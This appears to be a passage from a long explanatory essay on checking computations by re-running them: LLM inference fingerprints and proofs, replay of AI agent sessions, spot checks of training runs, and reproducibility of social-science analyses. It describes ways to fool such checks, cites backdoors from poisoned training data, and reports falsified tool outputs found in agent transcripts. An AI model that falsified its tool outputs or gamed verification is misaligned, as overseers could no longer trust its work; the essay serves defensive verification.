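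For other requests, the provider must say how it picks tokens and let customers set the seed. Some providers speed up generation by having a small model propose tokens for the large one to accept or reject. Karvonen and colleagues suggest a way to check output generated this way, which requires the provider to record how it chose each token, but they haven't tested it.

### Why checking is cheaper than writing

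A model generates tokens one at a time because it needs each token before it can start on the next. For every new token, the GPU has to read the weights from memory again, and it spends more time moving numbers than calculating. A checker already has the whole text, so the GPU can read the weights once and process all the positions in parallel. Gond and colleagues timed such passes for a model with 8 billion weights. The time per token fell from as much as 0.75 milliseconds in small windows to 0.05 milliseconds in windows of 512 tokens.

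Karvonen and colleagues estimate that checking an answer is three to five times faster than generating it. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), a report on training a model with the help of strangers' computers, reports that its checks were up to 100 times faster. Batching probably explains part of the gap, since a provider that generates many answers at once already spreads the time spent reading the model's weights across them. In either case, customers can check just a random sample of answers.

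### Fingerprints of the model's internal values

The checks in *INTELLECT-2* used TOPLOC, a method that compares the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates before the logits. Activations contain much more information than the chosen token, but they take up a lot of space, so the provider sends a short fingerprint of them instead.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) keeps the 128 largest values from the model's last layer once every 32 tokens, because rounding affects large values least. It packs these values and their positions into 258 bytes. The checker runs the text through the model and compares the values, allowing up to 38 of the 128 to differ substantially. In tests with different GPUs and software, honest runs never had more than 28 such mismatches. When the researchers secretly added instructions to the prompt, for example to praise tacos in every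 answer, there were at least 67. TOPLOC is worse at distinguishing 8-bit from 16-bit calculations.

Activation-DiFR, the other method from Karvonen and colleagues, sends random combinations of the activations instead. It detected 4-bit weights with an AUC above 0.999 from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. Neither method needs the seed.

However, these fingerprints show only that the activations match the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider can have a small, cheap model write the answer, run the advertised model once over the finished text, and send genuine fingerprints from that run.

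Karvonen and colleagues argue that this removes the main reason to cheat, because the provider still has to run the advertised model. That seems too optimistic, since by their own estimate one pass over a finished text is three to five times faster than generating it. A provider that used a cheap enough model to write the text would still save money. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC can't detect this. Token-DiFR can, at least in principle, because another model's tokens would often differ from the ones the advertised model would have picked with the same seed. Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both kinds of check when a lot depends on the result.

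### Cryptographic proofs

All of these checks require the model's weights. Anyone can run them on an open model, but only the provider, or someone it trusts with the weights, can run them on a closed one.

A cryptographic proof avoids this problem. The provider publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that binds the provider to those weights without revealing them. It then produces a proof that the committed model gave the stated output. The provider does nearly all the computation, and the checker can verify the proof quickly without running the model. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, a well-known proof system, took 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model and 2.4 seconds to check the proof.

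Older estimates of the cost are much too high. Ong and colleagues calculated that proving an answer of 2,000 tokens from a 13-billion-parameter model would take about 23 days, by assuming that every token needed its own proof. In fact one proof can cover many tokens. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) gives these measurements for zkLLM on a 7-billion-parameter model:

| Tokens covered | Proving time | Time per token | Compared with just running the model |
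|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 33.6 seconds | 33 milliseconds | 341 times as long |
| 2,048 | 47.8 seconds | 23 milliseconds | 249 times as long |

Newer systems are faster. *Sable* (2026) reports proving times of 0.48 to 0.75 trillionths of a second per parameter per token, against 30.2 for zkLLM. At those rates, proving 1,000 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model would take about 15 to 24 seconds, compared with 16 minutes for zkLLM. Part of the improvement comes from a faster GPU, and unlike zkLLM, Sable doesn't yet keep the weights secret. Proofs still take far longer than fingerprints. TOPLOC adds about a quarter of a millisecond per token to the provider's work.

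Proof systems also tend to work with whole numbers, so a proof may be about a converted copy of the model. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) reduce the work by proving only a few randomly chosen pieces of the calculation. They found that such a copy and the original agreed on the most likely next token at about 85% of the positions tested. A valid proof about the copy is therefore not evidence that the provider ran the original.

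*IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a compromise for closed models in which the provider proves how far its answers were from those of the claimed model, and the auditor looks at the pattern over many requests. Small rounding differences then don't matter, and the auditor doesn't need the weights.

### A false answer can pass

If a re-run produces the same text, the match shows at best which model produced it and with what settings. The answer can still be false. If a model gives the wrong birthplace for Feynman at temperature 0, an exact re-run will give the same wrong birthplace, and a cryptographic proof will confirm that the model wrote it.

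The same goes for claims about work an agent has done. If the leaf-sorting agent's model made up the score of 91.3%, it will write 91.3% again when given the same prompt and seed. To find out whether any training took place, the checker has to run the agent's commands as well as its model.

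## Can an AI agent's whole session be replayed?

An agent calls its model many times in one session. Between calls, the agent's software carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a request over the network, and passes the results back to the model. A trajectory is the list of these actions and results in the order they happened. To replay one, a checker needs the files and programs as they were at the start, and a way to handle changes in the outside world since then.

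Letting the model choose its actions again is a poor test of an old session, because it may choose different ones. Khatchadourian (2026), in *Replayable Financial Agents*, gave agents invented data problems from a financial firm and ran each case several times. With an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, all three runs reached the same decision on 84% of cases, but they used the same tools in the same order on only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, every run decided to quarantine the record, but only the first called the tool for passing the problem to a person.

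The checker normally takes the model's choices from the record and repeats the actions. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses much the same method to look for the causes of agents' failures. It treats the model's output as the one input that nobody can make repeatable, so it saves that output and re-executes the rest.

### Edits and commands

A coding agent's trajectory is reproducible if it meets two criteria. First, if a checker starts from the same commit as the agent and makes every recorded edit in order, the result should be exactly the files that the agent committed. Second, if the checker reruns every recorded command in the same folder, the printed output should be byte-identical to the output in the trajectory, as with reproducible builds.

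It is hard to invent a transcript that meets both criteria without running anything. But meeting them doesn't prove who did the work. A programmer could write the code, then make up a session in which an agent writes it, and the transcript would pass.

An honest session can easily fail a replay check. If the agent ran a code formatter, the formatter changed files without leaving a recorded edit, so replaying only the edits produces different files. If replayed commands must print exactly the same output, the session also fails when the tests print "48 passed in 3.21s" the first time and "48 passed in 3.19s" the second.

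### Recorded answers or fresh ones

People use "deterministic replay" for two procedures that test quite different things. Mudasiru (2026), in *Deterministic Replay for AI Agent Systems*, gives four reasons why an agent can't simply repeat an earlier run:

- The model chooses its words partly at random.
- Outside services change, so the same request can bring back different data.
- The networks that deliver web content attach technical headers to each response, and these vary.
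- The machine that runs the agent adds noise of its own.

Mudasiru's tool, agrepl, avoids all this by recording the session. It sits between the agent and the network and saves every request and response, including the model's. For a replay, it starts the agent's program again, blocks the network and answers each request with the saved response. In 250 replays of five workloads, it scored a perfect 1.0 for fidelity, and the median time per step fell by 98.3%.

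The perfect score isn't surprising, since the tool returns stored answers. The agrepl documentation describes replay as "a lookup, not a re-execution." This is useful for debugging because a programmer can reproduce the same failure repeatedly without paying for model calls. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a similar tool for testing agents.

Such a replay can still fail if the agent's program needs something that isn't in the recording. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested a recorder that supplied saved model responses but not saved tool results, and only two of ten workloads with tools finished. The recorder now supplies saved tool results too, and the replay stops with an error if it departs from the recording. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a strict mode that also catches steps that depend on something outside the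 record. An ordinary replay would miss a step that reads the clock, for example.

A successful strict replay shows that the program behaves consistently when given the recorded answers, but not that those answers were genuine. If someone changes an exchange rate in the recording from 1.06 to 1.16, every replay will use 1.16. As with compiled programs, a signature doesn't guarantee that the recording is genuine, and Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes that whoever holds the key can sign a false one. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found deliberately falsified tool outputs in over 7% of about 1,300 agent transcripts from a security incident at OpenAI.

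Live re-execution gets fresh answers, so its results can contradict the record. A checker needs this kind of replay if the worker may be careless or dishonest.

### A session in five steps

Suppose an agent is fixing an online shop that rounds prices down when it should round them to the nearest cent. The agent reads prices.py, changes one line and runs the tests, which print "48 passed". It then gets the exchange rate from a web service, which returns 1.1643 dollars per euro. Finally, it writes in a report that all the tests pass and that a €20 shirt now costs $23.29 instead of $23.28.

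In the left-hand replay, all tool results and model responses come from the recording:

| Step | Replay from the recording | A match in live re-execution confirms | Innocent causes of a live mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read prices.py | Returns the saved text | The starting commit contained this text | The agent began with changes that nobody had committed |
| Edit one line | Shows that the program requests the same edit | The edit produces the committed file | A person or a layout tool changed the file later |
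| Run the tests | Returns "48 passed" | The new code passes all 48 tests | A library has changed, or a test depends on the date |
| Query the exchange rate | Returns 1.1643 | The service still gives this rate | The rate has moved |
| Report | Returns the saved report | The report agrees with the fresh results | An earlier innocent mismatch has carried over |

If a replay from the recording goes wrong, the agent's program has probably changed or depends on something the recording left out. A mismatch in a live replay may have one of the innocent causes in the table, or the record may be false. For example, only a live replay will expose a false record of passing tests when the agent never ran them and three of them fail.

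Querying the exchange rate again on another day will almost certainly give a different number, so the checker should look up the rate for the original date from an independent source. The rest of the replay can use the recorded 1.1643, so that later steps start from the same input. The checker can also verify the report without a new model call, by comparing "all the tests pass" with the fresh test output and working out the two prices by hand.

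### How often live re-execution matches

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) re-executed sessions in which agents had tried to fix real bugs in Python projects. They started each replay in a fresh container, an isolated copy of the original software setup. After every command, they compared the printed output, the success or error code and the changed files with the record. They ignored details that naturally vary between runs, such as times, temporary file paths and memory addresses.

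On replay, 70 of 94 sessions (74%) matched all the way through. In 22 of the 24 failures, the first difference was in printed text, often because a command had printed a random token or listed items in a different order. With a second agent, 72% of sessions matched.

This example assumes that a session has an 80% chance of being genuine before the replay, and that an invented session has a 1% chance of matching (a guess). If genuine sessions match 74% of the time, a match raises the probability that the session is genuine to 99.7%, while a mismatch lowers it only to 51%. The checker therefore has to look at what differed before accusing anyone.

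Most of the 70 matches depended on a loose comparison. Only 28 had outputs in the same order. Another 32 matched after the researchers sorted the lines, and the last 10 matched only when the researchers ignored the order of the characters, which makes "19 passed, 91 failed" the same as "91 passed, 19 failed". This may be acceptable in research on honest agents' mistakes, but it is far too loose for checking a worker who might cheat.

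Some sessions are much easier to repeat. *Before the First Edit* (2026) reports that 236 of 240 replays of coding agent sessions reproduced the original output exactly. The other four differed only in the error text from attempts to install software without a network connection, and they ended with the same source files.

In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) examined whether differences in the text matter. They replayed 71 failed sessions from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps in which agents carry out tasks such as managing playlists. At first, 42 sessions matched in their printed output, database changes and test results. That rose to 68 when the researchers reset the random number generator to the same seed before every step. Logins caused many of the mismatches because AppWorld uses random numbers to create login tokens. Without the resets, all 41 sessions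 with at most one login matched, but only one of the 30 sessions with more logins did.

In 25 of the 29 original failures, the first difference was in the text about when a token expired. Liu and Lu ran the remaining commands anyway, and 24 of these sessions ended with the same database changes and test results as the recording, while the other didn't finish. The remaining four failures had matching text and test results, but their databases contained different data. Comparing only the printed text would therefore have rejected 24 sessions that ended correctly and accepted four whose data differed from the recording.

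### When the starting files are missing

All of these replays began from a known state. Records of ordinary sessions often lack one, because they contain only the files that the agent opened. *Trace2Eval* (Shi, Jie and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to rebuild the starting files and software for real coding sessions from evidence in the transcripts. The agents then replayed the recorded tool calls, repaired whatever gave the wrong result and tried again. An AI judge rated how well the results agreed with the record, and the average score was 0.9175 out of 1.

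That works well for the researchers' purpose of turning real requests into tests for other agents. It would be a poor check on the original worker, because the rebuilding agents adjust the starting files until they produce the recorded results, so a false transcript could also get a high score. The worker should save the starting commit and a list of installed software before the session begins, ideally somewhere the agent can't alter.

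Even then, an honest agent may rely on something it never wrote down. *HerAgent* (2026) lists settings that last only for the session, packages left over from earlier attempts, and commands the agent typed but never added to its script. The HerAgent system accepts a software setup only after running the finished script in a clean container. Other workers could do the same before handing over their work, which would spare the checker many false alarms.

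### Payments, messages and snapshots

Some steps are unsafe to repeat. If the agent paid an invoice or emailed a customer, re-running the session live would repeat the payment or email. The checker has to use the recorded response for that step or send the request to a simulated service, and neither method confirms that the original payment went through.

Repeated actions are also a problem when an agent resumes from an earlier saved state. In *ACRFence* (2026), which used simulated services such as a bank, the agent repeated a one-time action in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. *Always-On Agents* (2026) explains that a restored agent writes a slightly different request, so the outside service treats it as a new one. The survey's remedy is to record irreversible actions and return the saved result when the agent tries them again.

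Snapshots make repetition safer within a machine that the checker controls. A snapshot saves the machine's state, so the checker can run a risky command, inspect the result and then restore the saved state. It also lets the checker start at a late step without repeating the earlier ones. According to *DeltaBox* (2026), one common system takes 0.2 to 2 seconds to save a virtual machine this way.

A snapshot has to include more than the project's files. *DeltaBox* points out that undoing file edits while programs are still running leaves those programs in a state that no longer matches the files. In *Returning to Development States* (2026), agents resuming a task that depended on a database succeeded in four of five attempts from a full snapshot, but in none of five when they had only the saved code changes.

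Snapshots can also have gaps that are hard to notice. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) took snapshots of 24 states in a test environment whose tools sometimes fail at random, then restored five copies of each with the same seed as the live run. The snapshots had identical hashes. The copies of a state always behaved alike, but they differed from the live run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The snapshots didn't record how far the program had got through its sequence of random numbers. Saving that position as well removed all the differences. The checker should therefore compare a restored copy with the original run, not just with other copies.

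*Planarian* (2026) extends snapshots from the local machine to remote services, which works only if those services can save and restore their own state. A checker can arrange that for a test database but not for a real bank, so the checker should ask the bank whether the agent paid an invoice.

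## How can redoing a small part vouch for the whole?

A large training run can occupy hundreds of chips for weeks. Most checkers don't have the resources to repeat it, but they may still be able to repeat a few steps. To make this possible, the worker has to save the state of the run, mainly the model's weights, before and after each step. The checker loads the state saved before a step, redoes the step, and compares the result with the state the worker saved after it.

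Suppose that a fraction f of the steps is false, so that redoing them gives a different result. A step picked at random is then sound with probability 1 − f. If the checker picks k steps independently, the chance that all of them are sound is (1 − f)^k, so

chance of catching at least one false step = 1 − (1 − f)^k

If 1% of the steps are false, redoing k randomly chosen steps misses every false one with probability 0.99^k. A 95% chance of catching at least one requires that probability to be no more than 0.05, so k must be at least 299. The total number of steps doesn't affect this result, so 299 checks are enough for a job of 100,000 steps or ten million, and in the larger job they amount to 0.003% of the work.

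The formula allows the checker to pick the same step twice, and avoiding repeats slightly improves the odds of catching a false step. For ten checks on 200 steps, five of them false, *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) puts the exact chance at 22.8%, compared with 22.4% from the formula.

Spot checks do much worse when false steps are rare. These are the chances for 299 checks on a job of 100,000 steps:

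| False steps | Chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | almost 100% |
| 1,000 | 95% |
| 100 | 26% |
| 10 | 3% |
| 1 | 0.3% |

The checker would have to redo 95,000 of the 100,000 steps to have a 95% chance of finding a single false one. Sampling catches a worker who skips a tenth of the training to save money, but it will probably miss one decisive change. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) warns that a few poisoned training examples can be enough to plant a back door in a model. Checking later steps doesn't reveal the damage either, because if the worker alters the weights once and then trains honestly from the altered weights, every later step passes a re-run.

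Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested the formula on small neural networks. They simulated workers who stopped training early and filled in the rest of the record by repeating genuine statistics with a little noise. Software that read only these statistics could hardly tell the fakes from honest runs. Re-running ten random 50-step segments worked much better. When 10% of the run was made up, at most 35% of the fakes should have escaped according to the formula, and 31% to 49% did, depending on the type of network. At 30% made up, only 2% to 4% escaped, and at 50% none did. By the formula, re-running 29 segments would catch a run that was 10% fake 95% of the time. Re-running ten would catch a single altered segment only 1.5% to 12% of the time, depending on how many segments the run had.

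### Committing before the draw

A worker who knows which steps the checker will redo can do those properly and make up the others. The worker therefore has to commit to all the steps before anyone draws the sample.

The usual method is a Merkle tree. The worker hashes every saved state, then hashes those hashes in pairs, repeating until one hash is left, the root. Publishing the root commits the worker to every state, because changing any of them would change the root. If the checker later asks for one state out of a million, the worker sends it with about 20 hashes, which are enough to recalculate the root.

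The sample must come from randomness that the worker could not predict or influence, such as a public beacon, which publishes fresh random numbers at fixed times. Learning the draws partway through the run can also help the worker cheat. Nguyen and colleagues describe this weakness in their own design, which reveals some of the draws after each pass through the training data. Once all ten segments to be checked have been revealed, the worker knows that nobody will check the rest of the run. One remedy is to give every segment the same independent chance of being checked, so that earlier draws don't help the worker predict later ones.

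A commitment shows only that the worker hasn't changed the states since making it, but the worker may have invented them in the first place. The segments must also connect, or a worker could commit to an honest run and deliver a model from a different one. The checker can prevent this without re-running anything, by comparing the hash at the end of each segment with the hash at the start of the next, and the last hash with that of the delivered model.

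### Five pieces out of 163

In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong applied this to Llama-2-70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They divided the calculation behind its output into 163 pieces and committed to the values passed from each piece to the next. They then produced cryptographic proofs for five pieces. The checker verifies these proofs instead of redoing the pieces, but the mathematics of sampling is the same.

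Two of the five proofs always cover the same pieces, the one that takes in the prompt and the one that produces the answer. The other three cover pieces chosen at random from the remaining 161, so the chance of catching one bad piece among those is 3/161, or 1.86%, rather than the 3.1% you would get by dividing five by 163.

If a provider cheats on the same piece every time and each audit draws a new random sample, 37 audits give a 50% chance of catching it, and 160 give a 95% chance. A provider that falsifies a single important answer faces only one draw. Proving 20 random pieces instead of three would raise the chance of catching that falsification to 12.4%.

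Committing to all the pieces and proving five took 21 minutes, and checking the proofs took 46 seconds. However, running the model in the whole-number form the proofs require had already taken 13.5 hours. For a model with 1.1 billion parameters, proving seven of 47 pieces took 22% as long as proving them all.

Lim and Yong ran these timing tests without a beacon. Their software calculated the sample from the commitment, which is convenient but lets a dishonest worker keep trying until the sample misses every bad piece. The worker fakes a value, commits to it and looks at the resulting sample. If the sample includes a bad piece, the worker changes the fake value and commits again. On GPT-2, a much smaller model, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. A sample of ten from 25 eligible pieces should include at least one of two bad pieces 65% of the time, but the simulated cheat avoided detection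 after three attempts on average, or less than 40 milliseconds.

If the random number comes from a beacon, the checker must also accept only one commitment for each job. Otherwise, a worker could register many commitments in advance, wait for the random number, and present one whose faults the check would miss.

### Two workers and a referee

A second worker makes it much easier to find a single false step. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2013), in *Refereed delegation of computation*, describe a method in which a client gives the same job to several workers. If their results differ, a referee, who can be the client, finds out who is wrong by redoing very little of the work.

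Suppose the job has 1,048,576 steps, which is 2²⁰. Two workers start from the same state and report different results. The referee asks both for the hash of their state halfway through. If the hashes match, the workers must have parted in the second half, and if they differ, in the first half. The referee then halves the remaining range in the same way. If the workers parted at step 700,000, the search goes like this:

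| Round | State requested after step | Hashes | Steps still in question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 524,288 | Match | 524,289 to 1,048,576 |
| 2 | 786,432 | Differ | 524,289 to 786,432 |
| 3 | 655,360 | Match | 655,361 to 786,432 |
| 4 | 720,896 | Differ | 655,361 to 720,896 |
| ... | ... | ... | ... |
| 20 | 699,999 | Match | 700,000 |

After 20 rounds and 40 hashes, one step is left. The referee obtains the state after step 699,999, on which both workers agree, redoes step 700,000 and compares the result with the two hashes.

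A dishonest worker can't avoid being caught by sending false hashes during the search, which only change the step where the search ends. The two workers agree on the state before that step and disagree on the state after it. Since the honest worker's hashes are all correct, the state they agree on must be right, and the dishonest worker's version of the next state must be wrong.

Spot-checking 299 steps of this job would find a single false step about 0.03% of the time. The referee finds it every time and redoes only one step, but the client must pay for the whole job at least twice.

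The guarantee also depends on at least one worker being honest, which is a weaker requirement than a majority vote, where most workers have to be honest. But if both workers return the same false result, there is no dispute and the referee checks nothing. This could happen if they conspired or used the same faulty software, much as several rebuilders can share a corrupted compiler. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adds that if all the workers are dishonest but disagree, the referee will expose all but one and accept the remaining false result.

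*Verde* adapts the method to training runs. Hashing the state of a model with 8 billion parameters takes about 15 seconds, so doing it after every step would add too much time. The workers instead save, for example, 100 checkpoints spread over the whole run. The referee compares all 100 hashes at once to find the first interval in dispute, and the workers re-run that interval with checkpoints closer together. With 100 checkpoints per round, a run of a million steps needs three rounds instead of 20, and each worker repeats about 1% of the training.

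Even one training step may be too much for the referee's computer, so the search continues inside the step until it reaches a single operation, such as multiplying two tables of numbers. Redoing that operation takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

Two honest workers with different GPUs would normally end up in a dispute over rounding. To prevent this, Arun and colleagues wrote RepOps, a library that performs additions in the same order on every machine. It increased the training time of a billion-parameter model by 67% on one type of GPU and by 374% on a smaller one.

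### Proof-of-learning and its tolerance

Usually there is only one worker, so the checker has to rely on that worker's checkpoints. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed a way to do this, partly to settle disputes over stolen models, since a thief may have the final weights but not the checkpoints from the training that produced them.

The worker saves the weights at regular intervals, along with a list of the training examples used at each step. The checker loads a checkpoint, repeats the training up to the next one with the same examples, and measures the distance between the two sets of weights. Rounding differs between machines, so the checker accepts any distance below a set tolerance. The checker saves time by re-running only the intervals in which the weights changed most. Jia and colleagues reasoned that honest training moves in small steps, whereas a forger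 would need large jumps to reach the stolen weights.

Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, showed that forgers could exploit both the tolerance and the rule for choosing what to re-run. They also describe an earlier attack by Zhang and colleagues that exploits the tolerance. The forger places false checkpoints along a straight line from a random starting point to the stolen weights. If the line is 30 units long, dividing it into 400 equal parts puts neighbouring checkpoints 0.075 apart, within a tolerance of 0.1. The forger then alters the training examples so that training on them hardly moves the weights. When the checker re-runs an interval, the weights stay close enough to the next checkpoint to pass.

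Fang and colleagues found that a checker could stop this attack by requiring more frequent checkpoints and a smaller tolerance, but their own attacks worked under a wider range of settings and took less computation. The rule about large changes didn't stop forgers either, because a forger who knows the rule can make the largest changes valid and fake the others. A tolerance that accounted for the direction of each change stopped all the attacks known at the time, but the researchers couldn't prove that any tolerance was safe.

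Later experiments by Nguyen and colleagues show the same problem on a small scale. They measured each error relative to how far the weights should have moved, so a fake segment in which the weights didn't change scored 1. For their image classifier, honest re-runs varied so much that the limit was sometimes as high as 0.84. One fake run passed because the checker happened to draw a segment in which 35 of the 50 steps were genuine. That segment's error was 0.58, below the limit of 0.65 in that case.

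Random selection prevents a forger from knowing which parts of a training run will be checked, but it ignores warning signs. Xia and colleagues tried a compromise that takes most of the sample from the 15% of steps with the most unusual reported figures and the rest from the whole run. They tested it on training runs of 200 steps, tampering with five steps in each. When they quadrupled the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move, the compromise needed 19 checks for a 90% chance of picking a bad step, compared with 74 for purely random selection. When they skipped the updates, it needed 92 checks for the same chance in two of the three runs. The worker also supplies the figures that guide the selection and can smooth them to hide the bad steps, so purely random selection seems safer against a worker who knows the method.

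### Exact matches

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) uses hashes to detect altered records but still allows small numerical differences in re-runs, so that the method works with different hardware and software. Other recent schemes remove this tolerance by making training repeatable to the last bit.

Xia and colleagues replayed 2,100 training steps on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and every step matched the original bit for bit. They also tried a complete audit on a 100-step run in which they had planted three faults. The checker drew ten steps at random, accepted the first seven and rejected the eighth, because the size of the weight change was zero in the record but 0.085 in the re-run.

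That audit took 145 seconds, compared with 363 seconds for the training itself. To reach the eight steps, the checker had to replay 34 steps in all from earlier checkpoints, so checking even a small sample can take a lot of work. The method also requires the same type of GPU and the same software as the original run. Making the run repeatable and recording it slowed training of a 7-billion-parameter model by 13% to 50%.

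Donaghy and colleagues removed the need for matching hardware. They trained Open-1B, a 1.6-billion-parameter language model, using a newer version of RepOps that gives identical results on ordinary processors, Nvidia GPUs and Apple computers. They provide a hash for each of the 80,957 training steps, along with the training data and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can replay a step on an ordinary computer, although repeating the whole run on one would be impractical.

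The plan is for many volunteers to check different steps and pool their results. If they picked steps at random, they would need about 960,000 checks on average to cover every step, so assigning the steps would be far more efficient. Once honest volunteers have checked every step, they will have caught even a single false one.

Training that could be repeated exactly on such varied hardware ran about five times slower than training with ordinary optimised software. Partly for this reason, Donaghy and colleagues used only about a tenth as much training data as the makers of a comparable open model, and Open-1B does worse on standard tests.

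## What happens when published analyses are re-run on the same data?

Re-running a published statistical analysis usually takes far less computing power than repeating part of a training run. Much social science analysis can be run on an ordinary laptop. Getting the data and the code is harder than running the analysis.

SCORE, a research programme funded by the US defence research agency DARPA, re-ran published analyses on a large scale, and also tested claims with new data and with alternative analyses. For the re-runs, Miske and colleagues drew a random sample of 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018 in 62 journals, in fields from economics to psychology and education. They looked for each paper's data online and emailed the authors if they found none. They obtained the authors' data for only 144 papers, or 24.0%. For another 38, they found the original sources, such as census files,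 from which they could try to rebuild the dataset. They tested 143 of these 182 papers.

### How close counts as a match

The checkers counted a result as precisely reproduced if every statistic they compared, such as the sample size, the effect and the p-value, matched the paper. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least as strong as the one observed if there is no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.) They counted a result as approximately reproduced if the statistics differed by no more than 15%, or by no more than 0.05 for p-values.

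Suppose a paper reports an effect of 0.40 with a p-value of 0.03. A re-run that gives 0.35 and 0.06 is an approximate match, even though the result is no longer significant at the usual 0.05 threshold. A re-run that gives an effect of 0.33 has failed to reproduce the result.

By these definitions, 53.6% of the tested papers reproduced precisely and 73.5% at least approximately. When several teams had tried the same claim, the researchers kept the attempt closest to the original, which favored higher rates. But they counted seven papers as failures because the checkers judged their materials too incomplete or unusable to test.

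### With the code, without it, and from scratch

The accepted manuscript by Miske and colleagues breaks the results down by the materials the checkers had. Its totals differ slightly from the published ones: of 145 papers, 52.6% were reproduced precisely and 72.1% at least approximately. The numbers of papers are fractions because a paper with several claims can be split between rows.

| What the checkers had | Papers | Precise | At least approximate |
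|---|---|---|---|
| Data and code | 83.2 | 75.0% | 88.1% |
| Data only | 22.1 | 43.2% | 72.9% |
| Data they rebuilt from the sources | 39.7 | 11.0% | 38.1% |

The rates with data and code are slightly higher in the published version, at 77% and 91%, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). The rates for rebuilt data stayed the same.

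Checkers who had the code began by trying to run it almost unchanged, and the organisers asked them to spend no more than 30 minutes on this. This step produced a precise match for 62.6% of the papers. Checkers who had only the data wrote new code from the paper's description. This group covered so few papers that the true rate of approximate matches could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 89%.

### Checkers' mistakes or hidden errors?

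Checkers who had less information may have made more mistakes, or made different choices from the original authors. The authors' code may also have contained errors, which re-running it repeats but new code may expose.

The table can't show which explanation matters more, because papers weren't randomly assigned to include code. Authors who share their code may be more careful in general, and in this sample they mostly worked in economics and political science.

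A better test is to take a study whose numbers are known to be reproducible and give its code to a randomly chosen group of checkers. If the others fail more often, the original code can't be the cause. Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2025) did this in *The reliability of replications*, using a 2014 study of whether immigration reduces support for welfare. Two of the researchers had already reproduced its numbers independently, in different statistical software. The researchers gave 39 teams the paper and its code, and gave another 46 teams only an anonymised description of the methods and the direction of the results.

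With the code, 95.7% of the teams' results agreed with the original in direction and significance, compared with 89.3% without it. The gap was much wider for results within 1% of the original, at 76.9% with the code and 48.1% without it.

That gap of 29 percentage points is nearly as large as the 32-point gap in precise matches between SCORE's papers with code and those with data only. The checkers' own mistakes and choices could therefore explain most of SCORE's gap even if the authors' code had been perfect. The comparison is rough because SCORE's checkers knew which numbers to expect and could go back over their work when the results didn't match, whereas the teams without code didn't know.

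Hidden errors are common too. In *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research*, Brodeur and colleagues (2026) organised re-runs of 110 recent papers from 12 leading journals that require authors to share data and code. About 85% reproduced, but the checkers found coding errors in about 25%. They also rewrote 23 of the analyses in different software and found major differences in three and minor ones in ten.

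To find out how many of SCORE's failures came from hidden errors, researchers would need to obtain the original code for those papers and trace each difference to the line that caused it. Having several checkers write new code separately would also help. If they agree with one another but not with the paper, the paper is probably wrong, and if they all get different numbers, its description is probably incomplete.

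Breznau and colleagues calculated how many checkers this might take. If each has a 92.5% chance of being right, the average in their experiment, one checker falls short of 95% reliability. With three, the majority is right 98.4% of the time:

0.925³ + 3 × 0.925² × 0.075 = 0.984

This assumes that the checkers make their mistakes independently. An ambiguous sentence in the paper could mislead all three in the same way.

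On this evidence, checkers' mistakes and choices are probably the main reason for the lower rates, especially when checkers rebuilt the data and had to guess how the authors had merged files, excluded records and defined variables. But rebuilding can also expose errors in those steps, which a re-run misses if the authors share only the finished dataset. Only about 30% of the papers that Brodeur and colleagues examined came with the raw data and the code for cleaning it.

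### Why honest results fail to match

Breznau and colleagues also read the teams' code to see what had gone wrong. They found 29 plain mistakes by 24 teams. Some teams had copied a block of code and forgotten to change the variable's name, and others had mixed up the survey years 1996 and 2006.

Another 62 differences came from the teams' usual ways of working. For example, the original authors counted people who said they were "helping a family member" as part-time workers, but some teams counted them as unemployed or outside the labour force. Rounding also varied between statistics programs. R can round 0.125 to 0.12, whereas Stata, which the original authors used, rounds it to 0.13.

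Original authors make the same sorts of mistakes. They may copy a number into the wrong cell of a table, lose track of which file produced it, or leave a step out of the methods section. Miske and colleagues add that a re-run can also fail because the checker has a different software version or gives up too early.

A mismatch is therefore weak evidence of misconduct. Suppose that 2% of papers contain faked results (a guess) and that all of these fail the check, while honest papers fail 10% of the time when the checker has data and code and 62% of the time when the checker has to rebuild the data. A failure then raises the probability of faking from 2% to 17% with data and code, but only to 3% with rebuilt data. Even these figures are probably too high, because a competent faker would supply invented data that give the published numbers.

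### What a matching re-run can miss

As with the leaf-sorting script, a match shows only that the numbers follow from the data and code supplied. The major errors that Brodeur and colleagues describe include many duplicated observations, wrong labels on the main treatment variable, and statistical models that differ from those in the article. Someone who runs the code without reading it could get a perfect match despite any of these errors.

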